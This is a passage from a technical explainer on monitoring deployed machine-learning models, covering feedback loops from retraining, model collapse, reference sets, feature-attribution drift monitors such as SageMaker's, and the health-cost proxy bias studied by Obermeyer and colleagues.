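| 1 | 0 | Variance falls to zero | Errors shrank towards zero |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Variance settles at 99% of its original value | Errors stayed about the same |
| 1 | 3 | Variance triples each time | Errors kept spreading |

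Most combinations of the two settings led to one of the extremes. Khritankov conjectured in 2021 that a self-reinforcing loop exists when retraining keeps pulling the predictions closer together. The 2024 paper proves a version of this for errors that shrink to zero. Fybish and Susnjak, summarizing his other work, write that such a loop may become noticeable only after a model has been in use for some time.

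The simulations suggest that a change in the distribution of a model's errors can be an early sign of a loop. The errors were normally distributed at first but stopped being so as predictions entered the records, possibly because the records then mixed original and model-made outcomes. A house-price firm could look for an unusual number of sales at almost exactly the predicted price. To find out whether its model had really improved, however, it would need an independent measure, such as valuations by surveyors who haven't seen the predictions.

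### Mistakes that become labels

In medicine, a model's mistake can enter the records as a diagnosis. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) warns that when clinicians change their decisions because of an imperfect model, they also change the distribution of outcomes in future data. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) adds that updates can amplify a model's errors unless its owner works to prevent this.

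False positives can grow when a model is retrained on diagnoses that came from its own false alarms. Suppose a model wrongly flags 50 of every 1,000 healthy patients, and doctors accept half of these false alarms and record a diagnosis. The next version learns to flag patients like those 25 and also wrongly flags 50 new patients, for a total of 75. The version after that wrongly flags about 88, and with further retraining the number approaches 100. If doctors accept a fraction a of the false alarms, the number approaches 50/(1 − a), which is 500 when they accept 90 percent.

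The hospital's records would not show this growth. Once the model wrongly flags 100 patients and doctors accept 50 of the diagnoses, only the other 50 count as errors. The model also made 50 errors in the test before launch, so its false-positive rate appears unchanged even though it has doubled. The hospital could detect the problem by having specialists re-examine a random sample of flagged patients without seeing the model's output.

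Records influenced by one model can also harm models that predict something else. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that when doctors act on sepsis warnings, they prevent some deaths. A new mortality model then learns from records in which the usual link between patients' symptoms and death has weakened. Mount Sinai also says that retraining can help at first and then make performance worse. The provenance record should therefore include models with a different target.

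### Replacing a score that people act on

Successful treatment causes a different error by making high-risk patients look safe in the records. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), from a team also led by Liley, examines repeatedly replacing a score with a new one fitted to such records. The scores can alternate between two values, or settle at a point where they predict the risk that remains after people act on them.

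Suppose a group of patients has a 40 percent risk of emergency admission without extra care. In one practice, doctors give extra care, which halves the risk, to anyone whose predicted risk is above 30 percent. In another, doctors give more care as the predicted risk rises, so the actual risk is 0.40 × (1 − predicted risk). Each practice fits the next version of its model to the latest admission rate.

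| Version | Score with a strict cut-off | Score with gradual care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 24% |
| 3 | 40% | 30.4% |
| 4 | 20% | 27.8% |
| Later versions | Keep alternating | Settle at 28.6% |

With the strict cut-off, version 2 gives the group a low score because version 1 got them extra care. They then lose that care, and their risk returns to 40 percent. With gradual care, the final score matches the admission rate, so the model passes a calibration check, but the patients were better off under version 1, when their risk was 24 percent. The owner can't tell from a single retraining which of these patterns is under way, so they need to keep the scores and admission rates for several versions.

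The paper also shows that better fitting can lead to worse results. In the strict practice, a crude version 2 that did not capture the lower admission rate would still score the group at 40 percent, and the group would keep its extra care.

The team behind Scotland's SPARRA score built version 4 from records that version 3 had already influenced. Liley and colleagues say they couldn't study how the health service would work without the score, because it was already in use across the country. Ideally, a doctor would act on the version 3 score, then look at version 4 and act on that. The team considered this impractical and proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores.

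If extra care has lowered a patient's risk from 40 to 20 percent, version 3 still gives 40 and version 4 gives 20, so the doctor sees 40. The researchers found that taking the higher score slightly reduced ranking accuracy and calibration, which they considered acceptable to avoid underestimating risk. The method also preserves version 3's overestimates. If a new drug has made a condition less dangerous, for example, the patients keep their old scores. Repeating the method with every update would make this worse, because the highest of five scores is more likely to be too high than the highest of two.

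The influenced records also make it harder to compare the versions. Among the 50,000 people with the highest scores under each version, about 4,000 more in version 4's group were admitted or died within a year, which suggests that version 4 predicts better. But if doctors successfully treated people with high version 3 scores, those people count as false alarms for version 3. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from treatment prompted by version 3's scores, and Liley and colleagues don't estimate how much.

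An owner can avoid loops that run through retraining by not retraining the model. Version 3 kept the same formula from 2013 to 2023 and calculated new scores each month from patients' latest records. The health service planned to run version 4 in the same way. To test whether a fixed formula would lose accuracy over time, Liley and colleagues trained a model on data up to May 2014 and tested it at five dates from May 2015 to May 2017. They found no significant decline, although scores did become less accurate if they were not recalculated. Because version 3 was in use throughout, the test shows that a fixed model can stay accurate for three years under those conditions, but it does not rule out the score's influence on the records.

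### Generative models trained on their own output

The text, images or records that a generative model produces can end up in its successor's training data. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can result when models learn from their predecessors' output instead of real data.

The simplest case is a model that perfectly copies the frequencies in its training data. Suppose one of 100 real documents is in a rare style. If the model generates 100 new documents, there is a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none is in that style. If those documents replace the real ones as training data, the next model cannot produce the style. Over repeated rounds of retraining, more rare styles are permanently lost by chance, even though no model is faulty.

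The result changes if the owner keeps the old data and adds each model's output to it. Suppose a style makes up 10 percent of 1,000 real documents, and each model generates 1,000 more.

| Training data for each new model | Typical deviation from 10% |
|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 24 percentage points after 1,000 generations, and the style eventually disappears or takes over |
| All real and generated documents so far | Less than 0.8 points, however many generations follow |
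| 10% new real documents, 90% output of the latest model | About 2 points |

Accumulation works because each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its random errors matter less. The policing urn also accumulates its records, but it starts with only 10 incidents, so the early draws can shift its proportions a lot. The same kind of process stays close to the truth when it starts with 1,000 real documents. Newly collected real data also keep correcting the model as the world changes, which old data can't do.

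Keeping the old data doesn't remove systematic errors. If every model generates the rare style only 90 percent as often as it appears in its training data, replacing the data ten times reduces the style's share from 10 to 3.5 percent. Keeping the old data slows the decline, but the share still falls to 8.1 percent. Veprikov and colleagues cite an extreme case from Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in which a classifier that always chooses the most likely label predicts only the majority class. Adding its predictions to the training data makes the imbalance worse.

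Generated data can also come from sources other than earlier models. Vanin, Hagar and Glazier (2026), in *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, propose simulating tissues from biological principles to supply data on rare diseases. They recommend using this data to supplement real records and testing the resulting models on independent real data. This approach avoids training models on each other's output, but any mistake in the biological assumptions still enters the training data.

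An owner can check for model collapse by generating the same number of outputs from each version of the model and counting how many belong to categories that were rare in the original data. Average quality can stay high while these categories disappear. The count misses errors within a category, such as medical records that have the right diagnosis but impossible test results, so experts also need to review a sample of the outputs.

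### Running a frozen version beside the new one

When a new version goes live, the owner can keep an old one scoring the same cases in the background. Any difference between their scores then comes from the change of version. If the old version gives this month's applicants an average risk of 12 percent and the new one gives them 18 percent, retraining has raised the scores by 6 percentage points. The owner still has to find out whether that rise reflects a real increase in risk or the model's own influence on the records.

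*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* describes how updates that improve a model overall can introduce new errors that disrupt the people and software relying on it. Average accuracy can hide these errors. If two versions are each right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the new one may have fixed 40 old errors and made 40 new ones. Comparing the versions case by case reveals the new errors.

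*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) compares a model retrained on its old inputs with an update that also used laboratory results. In one experiment, if a hospital flagged the 10 percent of all patients with the highest scores, the retrained model would have flagged 8.0 percent of admitted patients who had no laboratory results, and the update only 0.8 percent. Most of the drop came from an input that recorded whether results were available, because the update had learned that untested patients were usually at lower risk.

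The study did not examine feedback, but such an update could start a loop if patients who don't trigger an alert are less likely to be tested. The study's design is useful for any update that changes both the inputs and the training records. Retraining on the new records with the old inputs shows how much of the change comes from the records, and then adding the new inputs shows the rest.

Comparing a model with a frozen version of itself has two main weaknesses. If the model's output changes an input, as when featuring a page raised its click rate, both versions use the altered input and may agree perfectly despite the loop. If people act on only one version's scores, their actions can change the outcomes and make the other version look more accurate, as in the SPARRA comparison.

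### An untouched reference set

A reference set consists of cases whose outcomes were measured independently and were not influenced by any version of the model. The owner keeps these cases out of training and scores them with every version. Comparing errors on this set with errors on live records helps to distinguish improvement in the model from the effects of feedback.

| Error on live records | Error on the reference set | Most likely explanation |
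|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The model has improved |
| Falls | Stays the same or rises | The records have moved towards the predictions, or the world has changed |
| Rises | Stays the same | The world has changed, or people are preventing the predicted outcomes |
| Rises | Rises | Retraining has made the model worse |

The reference set ages, so two of the rows have more than one explanation. For example, a sound new version of a lender's model may score badly on reference cases from before a recession. The owner can add recent cases from a holdout to check whether the new version is worse or the set is out of date. If the new version also does worse than the old one on recent cases that neither version influenced, external drift is a less likely explanation.

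The owner should compare the versions on the cases where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 80 of 1,000 reference cases, and the old version is right in 50 of them and the new one in 30. The new version is only 2 percentage points less accurate, but if the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time.

A reference set becomes less reliable with repeated use. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a method for blocking false improvements, notes that data leakage into the scores used to select a model inflates validation gains. It cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in 294 machine-learning papers across 17 fields. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an update passes by luck, as with repeated drift tests. If an owner tests 20 useless updates, each with an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that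 at least one passes is 64 percent. A second set reserved for the final choice reduces this risk.

Repeated updates can also cause a slow decline that researchers call bio-creep. If an owner accepts any version that is at most 1 point less accurate than its predecessor, ten updates can lower accuracy by 10 points even though each one passes. The owner should therefore compare each candidate with both its predecessor and the frozen first version.

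### The spread of predictions

The owner can also score the reference set with every model version to see whether predictions are getting closer together or further apart. Suppose version 1 of a house-price model gives predictions with a standard deviation of $120,000, and version 4 gives $90,000 for the same houses. Retraining has made the model's predictions for different houses more alike. In the policing example, under the rule that always sends the officer to A, the predicted shares move further apart, from 60 and 40 percent to 96 and 4 percent.

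The owner should also track the spread of errors on live records, because it can shrink even if the predictions remain as varied. A drop in either figure doesn't prove there is a loop, since removing a noisy input can narrow the predictions and better data can reduce the errors. Both figures can also stay constant while a loop does harm. If each version adds 5 points of risk to every patient's score, the predictions become less accurate but their spread doesn't change, so the owner needs to track the average too.

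### Training without the influenced records

The owner can estimate how the model's influence has affected its successor by training two versions with the same method, one on records the model influenced and one on records it did not, and comparing them on the reference set. This requires the provenance marks described earlier.

Suppose a lender has 50,000 ordinary records and 2,000 from a holdout in which loan officers never saw the scores. A model trained on the 50,000 records will usually perform better because it has more data. The lender should draw several random samples of 2,000 ordinary records, train a model on each, and check whether the holdout model's performance falls outside their range. The two sets of records should also come from the same period and the same kinds of applicants, or the comparison will mix feedback with external drift.

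A small difference doesn't rule out a loop. With only 2,000 records, random variation between models may be larger than the effect. The scores may also have influenced the holdout, for example if loan officers learned from the scores of other applicants. The method can't detect a loop that affects both sets equally, such as one that runs through housing prices. Where nobody has kept a holdout, as with SPARRA, the owner may have no suitable records.

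### Simulating the loop before launch

Before launching a model, its owner can simulate several rounds of prediction, action and retraining. The simulation needs a known truth, such as equal crime in two districts, and assumptions about how people will respond to the model. The owner can then vary how closely people follow the model, how strongly their actions change outcomes, and how often the model is retrained. The owner should also run the simulation without feedback to see how much versions of the model would differ by chance.

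A simulation can also test the other checks. The owner can plant a loop of known strength and count how often each check finds it within, for example, five retrainings. If the reference set is too small to reveal a loop that doubles the false-positive rate, the owner can enlarge it before launch, when cases the model hasn't affected are still easy to collect. But the simulation includes only the paths the owner has thought to model, so it won't reveal a loop that forms when, for instance, a competitor's model starts to learn from the same house prices.

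## Monitoring feature attributions

When a model's scores change, its owner usually wants to know which inputs caused the change. A feature attribution divides one prediction into contributions from the input features. Computing attributions doesn't require labels, so a lender can compare this week's attributions with those from training long before any loan defaults. The comparison can help an investigator find the input responsible, but it can't show why that input changed.

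### The Shapley value

The most common attribution is the Shapley value, which began in game theory as a way to share a group's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. The calculation needs reference data, usually a sample of training cases. Let v(T) be the average prediction when the features in a set T take the case's own values and all other features take values from the reference data. If the model has p features, the Shapley value of feature j is

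φ(j) = sum over all sets T without j of [|T|! × (p − |T| − 1)! / p!] × [v(T with j) − v(T)],

where |T| is the number of features in T. The second bracket is what j adds once the features in T are in place. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before j. The Shapley value is therefore j's average contribution over every order in which an analyst could add the features.

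Suppose a lender's model predicts a 60 percent chance of repayment on average. Filling in one applicant's income raises this to 70 percent, filling in only her savings raises it to 64 percent, and filling in both raises it to 80 percent. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 13 points. Savings add 4 or 10 points, for an average of 7. The two values add up to 20 points, the difference between her prediction and the reference average. Shapley values always add up to this difference.

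For a linear model the order makes no difference, provided the analyst draws each missing feature from the reference data without regard to the known ones. The formula then reduces to

φ(j) = coefficient of j × (value of j − mean of j in the reference data).

If each $1,000 of savings adds 4 points and the reference mean is $3,000, an applicant with $5,000 gets +8 points for savings.

Monitoring feature attributions requires fixed reference data. If everyone's savings rise from $3,000 to $4,000, the attribution for savings rises from 0 to +4 points. But if the lender also updates the reference data to the new mean, the attribution returns to 0 and no longer shows the drift.

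Some versions of the calculation draw missing values only from reference cases that resemble the applicant on the known features. A feature the model never uses can then receive an attribution, because it carries information about features the model does use. Two monitors that use different versions can therefore produce different attributions for the same model and data.

### Amazon's ranking score

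A monitor has to summarise the attributions of thousands of cases. Positive and negative contributions largely cancel out, so analysts usually average the absolute values to get one importance figure per feature. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a commercial system that compares the order of these figures at training with their order in live data. It uses a formula called normalised discounted cumulative gain:

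score = DCG / ideal DCG, with DCG = sum over positions i of a(i) / log₂(i + 1).

Here a(i) is the training attribution of the feature in position i of the live ranking. The ideal DCG is the same sum with the features in their training order, so the score is 1 if the order hasn't changed.

Suppose the training attributions are 0.5 for income, 0.3 for savings and 0.2 for years in the current job, and that income and savings swap ranks in live data. The divisors for the three ranks are 1, 1.585 and 2. The ideal sum is 0.5 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 0.789, and the live sum is 0.3 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 0.715. The score is 0.715/0.789, or about 0.91. The lender receives no alert, because the system sends one only when the score is below 0.90, the threshold given in AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*.

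| Live order, most important first | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, job | 1.00 | No |
| Income, job, savings | 0.98 | No |
| Savings, income, job | 0.91 | No |
| Savings, job, income | 0.86 | Yes |
| Job, income, savings | 0.84 | Yes |
| Job, savings, income | 0.81 | Yes |

After the missed swap, savings explain more of the differences between applicants' scores than income does. If savings are easier to fake than income, the lender would want to know about this change. The lack of an alert therefore doesn't mean that attributions are stable, even for the most important feature. Whether a swap triggers an alert also depends on the gaps between the training attributions. If these were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the same swap would score 0.82 and trigger an alert.

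Nigenda and colleagues wanted a score that responds to the size of attributions as well as their order. But their formula uses the sizes of the training attributions and only the ranking of the live ones. In AWS's hypothetical college admissions example, the attribution of the SAT score falls from 0.70 to 0.10, that of grades falls from 0.50 to 0.20, and that of class rank rises from 0.05 to 0.70. These changes give a score of 0.69. The score would be the same if the live values were 0.33, 0.34 and 0.35 respectively, nearly a three-way tie.

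The reverse error is more serious. Suppose a software change sends income to the lender's model in dollars instead of thousands of dollars. Income's attributions become about a thousand times too large, but the score stays at exactly 1 because income was already ranked first.

Averaging absolute values also hides gradual shifts. In a linear model with a normally distributed feature, moving every case up by 0.2 standard deviations raises the average absolute attribution by only 2 percent. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with 1,000 cases from each period would probably detect that shift.

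An alert doesn't identify the feature responsible. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the system evaluates one combined score, so the log entry has no field for a feature. An owner should plot each feature's signed attributions separately, which would reveal both the swap and the error in units.

AWS closed the monitor to new customers on July 30, 2026, though existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* lists attribution drift among the functions its suggested replacement supports, but gives specific replacement instructions only for data quality, accuracy and bias.

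Nigenda and colleagues suggest that attribution drift can give an early signal of falling accuracy without the expense of collecting labels. Their case study tests alerts for bias, so it doesn't provide evidence for this claim. Decker, Thon and colleagues object in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) that nobody has established when changes in attributions reliably indicate a drop in performance. They add that attribution methods can react strongly to small changes in the data.

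### Explanation shift

An analyst can also compare the whole distribution of attributions instead of a ranking of their averages. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) use the title term for any difference in attributions between training cases and new cases.

In the main experiment, a model learned to predict the product of two normally distributed inputs. The inputs were uncorrelated in the original data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data, with 50,000 cases in each set. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the individual inputs detected no change (p = 0.33 and p = 0.60), because each input's own distribution had stayed the same. The same tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10^(−147).

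A hand calculation explains the difference. Both inputs average zero, so if the analyst knows only one of them, the average prediction is zero whatever that input's value. Each input's attribution is therefore half the product. With a correlation of 0.2, the inputs have the same sign in 56 percent of cases instead of 50 percent, so the attributions are positive more often.

Since each attribution is half the prediction, the predictions shifted just as much, and monitoring them alone would have detected the change. Checking the correlation between the inputs would also have detected it, because at this sample size the correlation was about 45 standard errors from zero. The experiment shows that monitoring attributions has an advantage over common tests on single inputs, but not over every simple alternative.

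Attributions can be more sensitive than scores when other features add variation. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) found this in a simulation in a later version of *Explanation Shift*, where they added a third input to the target so that the model predicted the product of the first two plus the third. The third input makes the scores vary about 1.4 times as much but doesn't change the attributions of the first two. A test on the average score would therefore need about twice as many cases to detect the same change in correlation.

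Attributions can also reveal shifts in two inputs that cancel out in the scores. In another of the researchers' examples, the model adds two inputs, one spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the inputs swap ranges, the distribution of scores stays the same, but the average attribution rises by 1 for the first input and falls by 1 for the second.

Monitoring attributions raises no alarm when a feature that the model doesn't use drifts. In one experiment, shifting an irrelevant input up by one standard deviation set off a test on that input but left the attributions and predictions unchanged. This spares the model's owner some false alarms, but it can also hide a symptom of a feedback loop, such as non-native speakers abandoning a speech recogniser that doesn't use native language as an input.

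Linear models, which lenders often use, gain less from the method. With a fixed reference and the simple formula, an attribution is the input on a different scale, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives the same result for both unless the coefficient is zero. In the 2022 paper's linear example, a new correlation does change the attributions, because the example fills in missing values according to the correlation in the new data instead of keeping the reference fixed.

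To test all features at once, Mougan and colleagues propose a detector with three steps:

1. The analyst computes attributions for new cases and for cases from the training period that the model didn't train on.
2. A second, simpler model learns to tell from the attributions which group a case belongs to.
3. The analyst measures this second model's AUC on cases it hasn't seen. An AUC near 0.5 means that it can't tell the groups apart.

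With 1,000 test cases from each group, chance alone will move the AUC from 0.5 to anywhere between about 0.475 and 0.525. If the AUC is clearly above that range, the second model's coefficients indicate which features distinguish the groups.

The researchers tested the detector on US census data, using a model trained on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute exceeds 20 minutes. In the 2018 data, attributions were closest to the baseline in California and furthest from it in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. The detector used no labels, so the result doesn't show that the model predicted commutes less accurately in Puerto Rico.

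### Concept drift and the fixed model

The 2022 paper also includes an example in which the outcome is at first the square of the first input times the second, and later the first input times the square of the second, with a little random noise in both cases. The distributions of inputs, outcomes and predictions stay the same, but the attributions change. Attributions may therefore appear to have detected concept drift that every other monitor missed.

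However, the example compares two models, one trained on labels from before the change and the other on labels from after it. Suppose repayment first rises by 4 points for each unit of income and 2 for each unit of savings, and these effects later swap. For an applicant whose income is one unit above average, a model trained before the swap gives income +4 points, and one trained afterwards gives it +2 because the new labels reflect the swap. A lender still using the first model sees the same attributions before and after, including +4 for income, because neither the model nor the inputs have changed.

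The researchers narrowed their claims accordingly. In 2022 they presented explanation shift as a better indicator of changes in predictive performance than existing measures, but in 2023 they wrote that the method can neither detect concept drift nor predict a loss of performance. In his doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) presents the example as a negative result: "concept shift cannot be indicated by the detection of explanation shift". He adds that the comparison can still be useful when the new data have labels.

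One way to monitor feature attributions is to compute them for the same reference cases with the old and the retrained model. Any difference then comes from what the retrained model learned. But the old model may have affected the labels used for retraining, so a risk factor's attribution may shrink only because doctors acted on the old score, as could have happened with SPARRA.

### Why attributions cannot identify a cause

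The limit applies to causes as well as to concept drift, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. Once the analyst has chosen a method of calculation, an attribution depends only on the model, the case's inputs and the reference data. The formula contains no outcomes and no record of how the inputs came about.
2. Two situations can share all three and still differ in why the inputs moved, or in what outcomes follow.
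3. The attributions are then identical in both situations.
4. Any statistic based on the attributions is also identical, including the ranking score and the detector's AUC, so no choice of alert level can separate the two situations.

Suppose a lender's model starts from a 70 percent chance of repayment and adds 4 percentage points for every $1,000 of savings above $3,000. The savings of 1,000 applicants rise from $3,000 to $4,000 each, and their other inputs stay the same. In one scenario, each applicant borrowed the extra $1,000 from a friend the day before the bank printed the statement and returned it a day later. In a second, each applicant saved it from their wages. In a third, it is left over from an earlier loan that the lender's model approved.

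| Why savings rose | Attribution of savings | Predicted to repay | Actually repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed for a day (gaming) | +4 points | 740 | 700 |
| Saved from wages (real change) | +4 points | 740 | 740 |
| Left over from the lender's own loan (feedback) | +4 points | 740 | 700 |

The last column assumes that real savings protect borrowers as much as the old records suggest, and that borrowed money doesn't help them repay. An attribution monitor would raise the same alert in all three cases, or in none. In the second case, the alert would be a false warning about accuracy. If a recession cut repayment to 600 without changing anyone's inputs, accuracy would fall but the monitor would raise no alert.

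Outcomes let the lender distinguish real saving from gaming or feedback, but it needs information from outside the model to tell those two apart. It can check its own loan records to see whether an earlier loan preceded the rise. An independent measure, the average balance over six months, would help it identify money that stayed in an account for only a day.

Attributions could help to distinguish gaming from real improvement if the two change the inputs differently. People who game a score may change only the easiest input, while a household that really becomes more secure may improve on income, savings and job tenure together. But this difference would already be visible in the inputs. Once the model and reference are fixed, attributions are calculated from the inputs, so they can't add information about the cause. Reading a pattern as gaming also requires an assumption about what honest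 improvement looks like. If the assumption is that income and savings rise together, someone who saves $1,000 without getting a raise would be wrongly classed as gaming the score.

Attributions can still shorten an investigation, because they weight each input's change by its effect on the score. If 40 inputs have drifted but only the drift in savings has changed the predictions much, the lender can check savings first.

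### Attributing a shift to features or subgroups

Some newer methods explain the shift itself instead of comparing two sets of attributions. Decker and colleagues developed Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), which estimates how much performance has changed and divides the change among the features. One of their examples is a camera with specks of dirt on its lens. Retraining the model wouldn't clean the lens, so it helps the owner to know which parts of the image are lowering performance.

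XPE first pairs new cases with old ones by optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. It uses the old case to estimate what the new case would have looked like before the shift. It then resets some of the new case's features to their old values, recalculates the prediction, and repeats this for different sets of features. The Shapley formula combines the results into a contribution for each feature's shift. For example, an applicant with $4,000 in savings might be paired with an earlier applicant who had $3,000 and the same job tenure, so XPE would attribute the whole 4-point rise in her prediction to savings.

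The pairing that minimizes total movement may not match what happened. Suppose applicants fall into three savings brackets, and 100 people move from the lowest to the highest. Movement is commonly measured by squared distance. Moving 100 people by two brackets then gives a total of 100 × 2², or 400, while moving 100 from low to middle and another 100 from middle to high gives only 200. The method would select the second pairing, in which twice as many people moved half as far.

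Estimating performance without labels requires a further assumption because, as Decker and colleagues acknowledge, the task is impossible if any kind of shift could have occurred. In the savings example, an analyst who assumes that people with the same inputs still repay at the same rate would estimate 740 repayments. An analyst who assumes that the shift changed only the records, not the people, would estimate 700. The first assumption is right if the saving is real and the second if people are gaming the score, so the analyst has to know the cause before choosing between them. XPE outperformed several alternatives in experiments with images, audio and tabular data, but the experiments simulated faulty hardware, poor data quality and biased selection of cases, not people responding to a score.

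Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPSHIFT*, explain a change in the average prediction through changes in the make-up of the population. Their method uses a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a tree gives unemployed applicants a 20 percent chance of approval, employed applicants with low incomes 50 percent, and other employed applicants 90 percent. Two proportions then change:

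| | Before | After | Contribution to the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants with a job | 60% | 70% | +5.2 points |
| Share of employed applicants with low incomes | 50% | 40% | +2.6 points |
| Average prediction | 50.0% | 57.8% | +7.8 points |

Changing only the employment share raises the average by 5.0 points, and changing it after the income share raises the average by 5.4 points. The Shapley value for the employment share is the mean of the two, 5.2 points. The method uses proportions within a subgroup, such as the share of low earners among employed people, because an analyst can change one without adjusting the others. Subgroups' shares of the whole population must add up to 100 percent, so an analyst who changed one would have to choose arbitrarily how to adjust the rest.

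For a model made of many trees, Bewley and colleagues apply the method to each tree and keep the one that leaves the smallest part of the shift unexplained. They tested this on breast-cancer records with a forest of 100 trees. The average predicted rate of malignancy was 25.3 percentage points lower for later cases than for those reported in January 1989. The unexplained part ranged from 31.2 percent for the worst tree to 0.4 percent for the best. With the best tree, the method attributed most of the drop to a larger share of cases with low scores for one feature of the cell nucleus. For other kinds of model, such as neural networks, the method builds a separate tree as a substitute for the model's structure.

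A small unexplained part means that the chosen proportions account for the change in the average, but the reason those proportions changed may still be unknown. The 0.4 percent is also a net figure, so opposite changes can cancel out. If the model's average prediction rose by 10 points in one half of the tree's cases and fell by 10 points in the other, the unexplained part could still be near zero.

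An analyst who has labels can also break down a loss of performance. Among the related methods that Bewley and colleagues review, one by Cai and others splits the loss into a part due to different inputs and a part due to different outcomes for the same inputs. Another, by Liu and others, builds on this by searching for the groups in which outcomes have changed most.

| Method | What it compares or explains | New labels needed | What it adds |
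|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's ranking score | The order of features by importance | No | A single number for routine alerts |
| Explanation shift detector | The distribution of attributions | No | Sensitivity to combinations of inputs |
| XPE | An estimated change in performance | No, but strong assumptions | The features through which a shift does damage |
| SHAPSHIFT | A change in the average prediction | No | The subgroups whose shares have changed |
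| Cai and others | A measured change in performance | Yes | A separation of changed inputs from changed outcomes |

If the lender had repayment labels for the 1,000 applicants in the savings example, it would find that the repayment rate among people with $4,000 had fallen from 74 percent to 70 percent. This rules out the explanation that applicants really saved more and the relation between savings and repayment stayed the same. But gaming, feedback or a mild recession could each cause this drop.

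## Whether explanations reveal reliance on a proxy

Feature attributions can't show why an input changed, but an investigator might still use them to find out whether a model relies on a proxy. How much they help depends on whether the proxy is an input or a label. A proxy input is a feature that a model uses instead of the one it should use, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray instead of the bone. A proxy label is an outcome that developers train a model to predict instead of the one they care about, such as health care spending instead of illness.

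An accurate explanation could expose a proxy input, such as the tag, by showing that it contributes to the prediction. It can't expose a proxy label in the same way, because a model that predicts spending well uses features that do predict spending, and the explanation would show the model doing what its developers trained it to do.

### Health costs in place of health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of a proxy label, a commercial model that US health systems used to choose which patients with complex illnesses would get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The model used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their medical costs in the next, and the health systems treated this prediction as a measure of need. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients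 for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

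However, the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The gap in illness arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system.

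An attribution would not have exposed the problem. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one received $9,000 of care last year and the other received $7,000 because she couldn't get time off work for appointments. If the model adds 50 cents of predicted cost for every dollar spent last year, the first patient's score is $1,000 higher. A correct attribution assigns the whole difference to last year's spending, which is a good predictor of next year's, and none to race, because race wasn't an input. A reviewer who already doubted that spending was a fair measure of need might take this as a warning, but the attribution would not reveal how much sicker the overlooked patients were.

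Standard validation would probably have missed the problem too. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure of how much care people use, so the model would have passed.

Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the gap with an independent measure built from diagnoses, laboratory tests and vital signs. They ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on patients' measured health. Their measure can still undercount illness in people who see doctors less often, because they have fewer chances to receive a diagnosis. If this affected Black patients more, the true gap was larger than 4.8 to 3.8.

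The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of records, each to predict a different label. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| What the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
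| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted each outcome reasonably well, but the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high in the last model as in the first. An owner who compared only accuracy could have concluded that the choice of label didn't matter.

Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made their share 18.3 percent, and the difference between the two figures could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have raised their share to 26.9 percent.

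The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, with no other change to how the model was built.

### Planted signals in medical images

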